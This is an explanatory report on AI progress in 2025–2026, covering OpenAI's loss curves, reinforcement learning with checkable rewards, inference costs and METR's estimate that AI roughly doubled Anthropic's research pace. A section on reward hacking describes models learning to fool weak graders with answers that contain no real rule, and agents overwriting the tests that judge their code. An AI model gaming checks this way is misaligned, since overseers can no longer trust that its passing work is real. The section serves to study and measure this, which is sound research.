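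The size of the jump OpenAI needed depends on two unknown numbers, the exponent and the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. An exponent of 0.05 is close to the one in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, but the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues implies about 0.18 when model size and training text grow together. The table starts from a loss of 0.90 and shows how much these two numbers affect the jump.

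| Lowest possible loss | Exponent | Fall in one year if compute grows fivefold | Growth in effective compute needed for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 45-fold |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 20,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 16-fold |

The values in the last column range from a slow year's progress to an impossible amount, so the loss figures alone are not enough to determine how much OpenAI's methods improved. The third column shows that in all four cases, fivefold growth in compute would have lowered the loss by more than the 0.022 a year that OpenAI managed before 2026. The earlier period was unusually slow, which explains part of the contrast with 2026.

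### The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's products improved a great deal while the loss of their base models stood still. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of that 2020 study, compared the two in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results on many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

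| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss changed by 0.002. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did but scored 12 points lower, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering.

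The same pattern continued until the end of 2025. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155 in December, although GPT-5.2's base model had a loss close to GPT-4's. Epoch AI also found that, from April 2024, the best score across all companies rose almost twice as fast as before. Benchmark progress sped up in the middle of the period when the loss of OpenAI's base models stayed flat, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

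OpenAI's pretraining research may have made progress even though the loss stayed level. Some of these models probably shared a base model, which would explain why GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so the points on the chart are not all separate attempts to improve. Companies were also using better methods to make models cheaper, an advance that does not appear on a chart of loss. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in December 2024, describes a year of smaller models that matched or beat larger ones. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Anthropic's previous top model on a number of benchmarks, and the text it wrote cost a fifth as much.

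Larger models had also been disappointing. In late 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* that the models underlying ChatGPT were improving more slowly. OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, its reception strengthened doubts about larger pretraining runs, even inside AI companies.

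The analysis firm SemiAnalysis disagreed at the time, as Understanding AI reports. It wrote that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as much as its size predicted, and that Anthropic had kept it to generate training data for a smaller model. OpenAI's loss figures support part of this argument. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4, so the extra compute had improved prediction, but the improvement was small compared with what spending the same money on post-training could achieve.

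### Delayed research and unused computing power

OpenAI attributes the acceleration "mostly to the outcomes of long term research and compute investments" and only a smaller part of it to automation. This is the best-informed account, but it does not explain why the investments produced these gains in 2026 rather than steadily over the preceding years.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, offers a more specific version. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept having ideas and the company kept acquiring chips. In gw's account, when OpenAI solved its pretraining problems in early 2026, it could apply two years of ideas at once and then train with much more computing power than before.

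The dates are reasonably consistent with continued increases in scale. By late March 2026, OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as bringing together two years of research. gw estimates that the model that produced the mathematics results came five or six months later. Most outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, which leaves time for one or more increases in scale after Spud.

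The losses also suggest catching up. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.5, a model from after the bend, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The first part of the fast decline only brought OpenAI's main models back to where its largest experiment had been more than a year earlier. Over the four years from ChatGPT's release to November 2026, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, an average of about 0.06 a year, which is much slower than 0.156 a year.

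It would be hard to say how much of the jump came from ideas and how much from chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company testing such a method would see little benefit in small runs, then get the gains from the method and the extra compute at the same time in a large run. If several of OpenAI's ideas were like this, a delay in scaling up would also have delayed the gains from research.

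gw presents this account as the explanation that others should have to disprove, and does not claim to know that it is right. It relies partly on reported remarks and on guesses about which model is which. Even so, it accounts for both the flat stretch and the rapid fall, and it is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation. It also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has used up the saved ideas and the spare computing power, loss should fall more slowly again.

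### Help from AI

If AI systems had become good enough to do pretraining research, loss could have fallen faster even without a backlog of ideas. OpenAI reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" to its most recent models, but doesn't estimate how much they improved the models.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI help caused the bend itself. A model that OpenAI released in early 2026 had to be designed and trained before then, so any AI help would have come mostly from the weaker agents of 2025. AI could have contributed much more to the models released from the summer onwards. Those models account for most of the decline, so AI help may have sustained it after other causes started it.

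AI could plausibly help in at least one way. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data could have come from simply training small models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that worked best. An agent can run many such trials without a deep new idea. A comparison of training runs with and without AI-proposed changes would settle whether AI helped, but OpenAI has not published one.

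### Could the measurement be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. This could have happened in several ways, not all of which would skew the curve in the same direction.

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4 reads some code as 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token.

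If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o was better than its published loss suggests, and the flat stretch is partly a measurement artifact. The later fall is harder to explain this way. A change of tokenizer could lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.76 only if it split the same code into about 19% more tokens. That would make every model slower and more expensive to run, so a company would have little reason to do it.

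OpenAI acknowledges that its test set contains only a small amount of text, which makes the exact losses uncertain. Random error should affect all the models similarly, though, because they were tested on the same code. It could obscure when the bend occurred, but it is unlikely to produce a long run of steadily falling losses.

A more serious possibility is that newer models' training text more closely resembles the test. If they train on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, their loss on its codebase will fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI warns that the measure is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on, and a smaller shift in training data could have happened since. Patel and Han did not use loss on a fixed text in their experiments because the models they compared had trained on different data.

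METR's chart uses models' release dates. If OpenAI began releasing models sooner after training them, the recent losses would be closer together on the chart and the line would look steeper.

These effects could considerably change the size of the acceleration. They probably cannot explain all of it, because models at the new loss levels also became much stronger in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a quirk of the test text could not have caused that. Measuring the same 13 models' loss per character on ordinary prose would show how much of the fall is specific to code.

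### What other companies have reported

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic became the second of the leading companies to publish a loss curve. Kaplan's charts show loss falling over time at both companies. Anthropic measures loss on its own text, so it is more useful to compare each company's curve with its own models' capability scores than with the other company's curve.

Anthropic's models also improved during a period when their pretraining barely did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, according to IT之家. Two companies with different data and methods therefore both made large gains after pretraining.

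Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many far less. The largest runs in the industry had probably passed that level by the start of the year. Anthropic's models were among the best in the world, so better methods and data must have produced much of the improvement that would otherwise have required a larger run. This makes it more plausible that improved methods could account for a large part of a rapid fall in loss, though it does not show what happened at OpenAI.

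Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the development of Microsoft's own models, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, so the two companies' results can be compared directly. That is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and far below the level of about 0.90 where OpenAI had been stuck until the end of 2025. Because a second company reached the new range, it is less likely that OpenAI had made one secret discovery. The evidence would be stronger if it came from a rival, since Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI and a major investor in it. One model is also not enough to tell whether Microsoft's progress sped up at the same time.

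### What loss leaves out

The biggest thing that loss leaves out is everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI says its models became drastically more capable when it taught them to reason at length, but their loss did not change. Loss can even rank two products in the wrong order, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 shows. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

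Average loss also doesn't show which tokens improved. In a 1,000-token program, perhaps 20 tokens determine the important choices, such as which method to use, and the rest follow fairly easily. If a new model raises the probability of those 20 from 10% to 50%, the average loss falls by 20 × ln 5/1,000, or 0.032. Multiplying the probability of every token by about 1.03 would lower the loss by the same amount. The first improvement might make a model useful for programming when it wasn't before, while the second might make no noticeable difference.

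Equal drops in loss may not be equally important either. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable error, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the rest. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as its models approach the minimum, so the models' abilities might keep growing as quickly even if loss fell more slowly. Because the minimum is unknown, a slowdown in the loss curve would be hard to interpret.

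Suleyman has suggested that companies report their losses in bits per byte to make them easier to compare. This measure divides the total loss on a text by the text's length in bytes, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. The companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. Kaplan points out that a measure becomes easier to manipulate once it becomes a target, and that would apply to loss if companies adopted it as a limit on development. A developer could train a model to do unusually well or badly on the agreed text without changing its other abilities.

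## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

Much of the improvement in OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and from longer reasoning before each answer. Longer reasoning takes more computation every time someone uses a model. Researchers still disagree about whether such progress will stay affordable and whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

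### Learning from attempts that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts, and an automatic check decides which of them were good. The check might compare a final answer with the known one, or run a program against a set of tests. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. The system picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the solutions differ.
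2. A program called a verifier checks each solution and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in the others become less likely.

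Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A correct attempt changes the model more when success is rare, because its advantage would be +2.65 if it were the only correct one and +0.38 if seven were correct.

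If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This makes it hard to teach a model with RLVR to solve the problems furthest beyond its current ability.

The method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Training needs a very large number of attempts to favor the useful steps over the useless ones.

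### DeepSeek-R1 and what has changed since

The best-known published account of RLVR came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without being trained on worked examples in between. At each training step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places.

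R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, although the training did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, presumably because doing so led to correct answers more often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek began training with a few thousand readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. It also trained separate neural networks to score how helpful R1's answers were in ordinary conversation, because no simple program can check that. DeepSeek used these helpfulness scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

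Companies have since applied reinforcement learning to messier work. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* is a 2026 interview with a co-leader of the OpenAI team that puts together the final training of its models. Dubois says that OpenAI optimised its early reasoning models mainly for problems with checkable answers, such as coding competitions, and later adapted the same methods to make models useful in real jobs. By his account, around December 2025 the models became reliable enough to do a significant part of OpenAI's own work. He also says that an agent may work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes it hard to work out which of its actions contributed to the result. R1 hardly faced this difficulty.

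More reinforcement learning generally helps, but the gains on any one set of tasks run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits them with an S-shaped curve,

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ),

where *R* is the share of attempts that succeed, *R*₀ is the share at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*ₘ is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and has *B* = 1, it reaches 40% at *C*ₘ, 56% with ten times that compute and just under 60% with a hundred times. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves gave reliable forecasts in mathematics for up to twice the compute already spent, but did less well for coding and planning.

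### Spending more computation on each answer

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so it can apply far more computation to a hard problem by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. It can also use intermediate results in later steps and go back to correct mistakes.

Another way to spend computation is to try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

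1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.1 of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. A model's pass@*k* is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts.

This is only useful if a person or program can recognise the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all 20 programs and keep one that passes, but someone who asks for 20 business plans still has to judge which is best. When no check is available, a system can take the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. This method fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer appears in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, more attempts make the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

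The formula also assumes that every problem has the same *p*. If a model always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the others, more attempts won't raise its score.

Companies sell extra computation as a separate product. Dubois says that GPT-5.5 Pro differs from GPT-5.5 Thinking basically in how much computation OpenAI uses for each answer. He adds that doubling it may bring only a small gain, and that he rarely uses Pro because he doesn't like waiting, while many mathematicians leave it running for an hour or two. A smaller model can partly make up for less training by using more computation per answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute, and finds that performance levels off once a model has used enough tokens.

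### Why mathematics and code improved fastest

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer cheaply and reliably. Developers can therefore grade millions of attempts during training without paying people to read them, and a released system can make several attempts and keep one that passes the check.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit, mainly those from the following six months.

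| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of task at which a model succeeds half the time | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No sign of it |

For the first three measures, two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

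On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. The benchmark gives a model five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Alternatively, progress may have sped up undetected, because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

The analysis cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies scaled up training and began using long reasoning within the same few months. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are weak evidence that progress accelerated equally in other fields, such as legal work or management.

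### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Reinforcement learning favours whatever the grader accepts. If some attempts happen to exploit a flaw in the grader, they get a positive advantage, and similar attempts become more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, demonstrate this with puzzles about trains. In a simple version, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The task is to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can instead write "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A checker that tests only whether each train has the right label will accept this list, although it contains no rule. To catch this, the team renamed the trains and checked each answer again. The real rule still worked, but the list failed.

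Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, gave such lists in place of rules, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models without this training never did. The models took 458 of these shortcuts in the harder half of the puzzle levels and 40 in the easier half. Longer reasoning also made shortcuts more frequent. GPT-5 mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

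That comparison alone does not prove the training was responsible, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy with the weak checker learned the shortcut partway through training and used it more and more, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains did not learn it.

The problem is likely to grow as companies move beyond mathematics and code, because the grader is often another AI model that follows a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two such graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference graders 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. Under the weaker grader, the model's score rose sharply, but the panel's ratings improved much less, and quality peaked partway through training.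 Under the stronger grader, the score and the panel's ratings rose together. Better graders help, but a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know whether the grader is good enough.

Researchers also disagree about where the cheating comes from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views. In the first, training is robust to a grader's mistakes, and the model inherits any cheating from pretraining. In the second, reinforcement learning amplifies the cheating. Helff and colleagues' experiment supports the second view, at least for a flaw that a model can exploit in the same way on every problem. Agents can cheat more openly, for example by overwriting the tests that judge their code.

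### Do the gains depend on ever more expensive inference?

A company pays for training once, but it pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. If recent progress came mainly from longer reasoning, further progress could become too expensive.

Toby Ord tried to separate the gains from reinforcement learning from those of longer reasoning in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at different lengths, with its predecessor, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He estimated how well the new model would score if it used only as many tokens as the old one, and attributed the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

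| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the old model's answers. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the benefit to training and half to longer reasoning. Ord credits a larger share to longer reasoning because he takes into account that the new model wrote about twice as much as the old one even with its reasoning mode off.

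Part of the disagreement is about how to divide the gain between training and longer reasoning. Without the training, the old model probably could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so most of the 28 points required both. Ord's split is still the relevant one for cost, since customers pay for the tokens however the gain is divided.

Two months later, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a chart from METR to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. o3 reached that limit at 1.5-hour tasks, where it cost $350 an hour. One attempt at such a task would cost $525 and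 fail half the time, whereas the engineer would cost $180.

Ord worries that published time horizons increasingly show what models can do at any price rather than what is worth paying for. He calls his evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were provisional estimates that may have been several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that an agent uses more tokens on a longer task just as a person needs more hours. Suppose one model does a one-hour job for $6, and its successor does a four-hour job for $24. The second job costs four times as much, but each costs 5% of what an engineer would charge at $120 an hour. Progress can continue this way as tasks get longer. It becomes unsustainable only if the cost rises as a fraction of the human cost, for instance if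 the four-hour job costs $240, or 50%.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It illustrates the argument with invented data, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

The two positions are partly compatible. Ord's comparison of the Claude models covers the switch from ordinary models to reasoning models, when token use jumped, while Redwood Research mainly describes later improvements from one reasoning model to the next. Developers have also worked to shorten the reasoning. According to Dubois, GPT-5.5 was about twice as fast as its predecessor on most tasks, and larger base models usually need fewer reasoning tokens. There is good evidence that much of the first reasoning models' improvement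 came from longer answers, but much weaker evidence that later progress requires spending an ever larger share of what a person would cost. Plotting each new model's hourly cost against its release date would test the second claim directly, and Ord has urged METR to do this.

### New abilities, or existing ones made dependable?

If reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities a base model already has, pretraining limits what it can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence for this limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. The trained models were far better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base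 model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

For example, suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

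Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had reached the right answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Recall of facts follows the same pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on factual questions by about 15 percentage points, including on questions from other collections, so the models must already have stored many of the answers.

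The opposing evidence comes mostly from artificial tasks, in which researchers can control what a model has seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual functions but no combinations of them, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach the models to combine them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles that required arithmetic expressions of unfamiliar forms.

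Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest that training can enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before just by improving steps it could already do. If a problem needs five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, which looks like complete inability. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole problem to 0.7⁵ = 17%.

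Being able to do each step of a problem is not always enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts. But it brought no improvement when the model had never seen a combined example, which conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also found that a model trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% on chains of four text operations. After a warm-up on combined examples, the model scored about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%.

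*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely reason for the conflict. Small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning they never solved a test problem that combined the two.

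| Model and earlier training | Success on one attempt, before → after | Success within 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, single operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, single operations only | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |

The training records showed that Gemma, the apparent exception, could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Qwen had none, so all its advantages were zero, which left reinforcement learning no signal to learn from. Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions when their models start with slightly different chances of success.

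A little outside help can also give a model its first success on a problem. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability came from the stronger model.

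The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and improved their success rate both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts. Its results suggest that supervised fine-tuning beforehand, not reinforcement learning itself, narrows the range of solutions a model tries.

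Part of the dispute is about the word "new". A base model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%, and no experiment can show that the rate is exactly zero. But someone who needs one correct answer can't use a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts, so a model that learns to find it half the time has, in practice, gained an ability. Dubois similarly thinks that everything may already be latent in a model trained on the whole internet, but that scaling up reinforcement learning has clearly produced useful abilities, such as a model checking and correcting its own work.

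The experiments used models with about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and far less training than the leading companies can afford, so they cannot show how much reinforcement learning can improve those companies' models. They suggest that reinforcement learning benefits from better pretraining. If a base model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success to learn from. If better pretraining raises the rate to 2%, that chance becomes 28%.

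## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use their own models for much of the research on improving pretraining and reinforcement learning. Agents write code, run experiments and look for faults, while people mainly decide what to try. The best outside evidence suggests that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. This estimate is rough, and it is far below the gains that Anthropic's employees report in their own work, partly because a company's progress depends on much more than how fast each person works.

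### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small team from METR studied Anthropic's research and development (R&D) for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave the team internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute, staffing and spending on agents. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

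The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's findings, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and other data, METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

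METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Compute kept growing and improving the models, but its growth did not accelerate. The extra progress must therefore have come from better methods and data, and their contribution must have grown by more than the overall speedup. Suppose the earlier rate of progress was 1, with half from compute and half from methods and data. If the total is now 1.9 and compute still contributes 0.5, methods and data contribute 1.4, which is 2.8 times as much as before.

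METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025. If the 80% is exact, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been otherwise. This is consistent with Anthropic's position in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company said Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its main software, but that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were getting too easy to measure further improvement.

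### How much depends on the trend line?

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Including them makes sense for measuring how fast Anthropic's research is moving, because release dates also depend on business and safety decisions, but nobody outside the company can test them.

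Another objection is that scores may have made a single jump. In early 2026 Anthropic built Mythos Preview, the first in a line of models above Opus, previously its top line. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year, and one year a move to a much larger model adds another 10. Its score rises by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, even though its research has not sped up.

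Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone could support such an account, but that the unreleased ones rule it out because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview. A jump combined with a faster trend is harder to dismiss. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the steeper line began ten weeks later to give researchers time to use a better model. dprkay guesses that the pace has now roughly doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

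METR itself notes that the index consists largely of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. This is not very likely for the industry as a whole, since the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 came near the start of METR's main comparison period. Anthropic's progress could still have been slow by its own standards, because its pretraining barely improved for part of that time.

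NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of their conclusions. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

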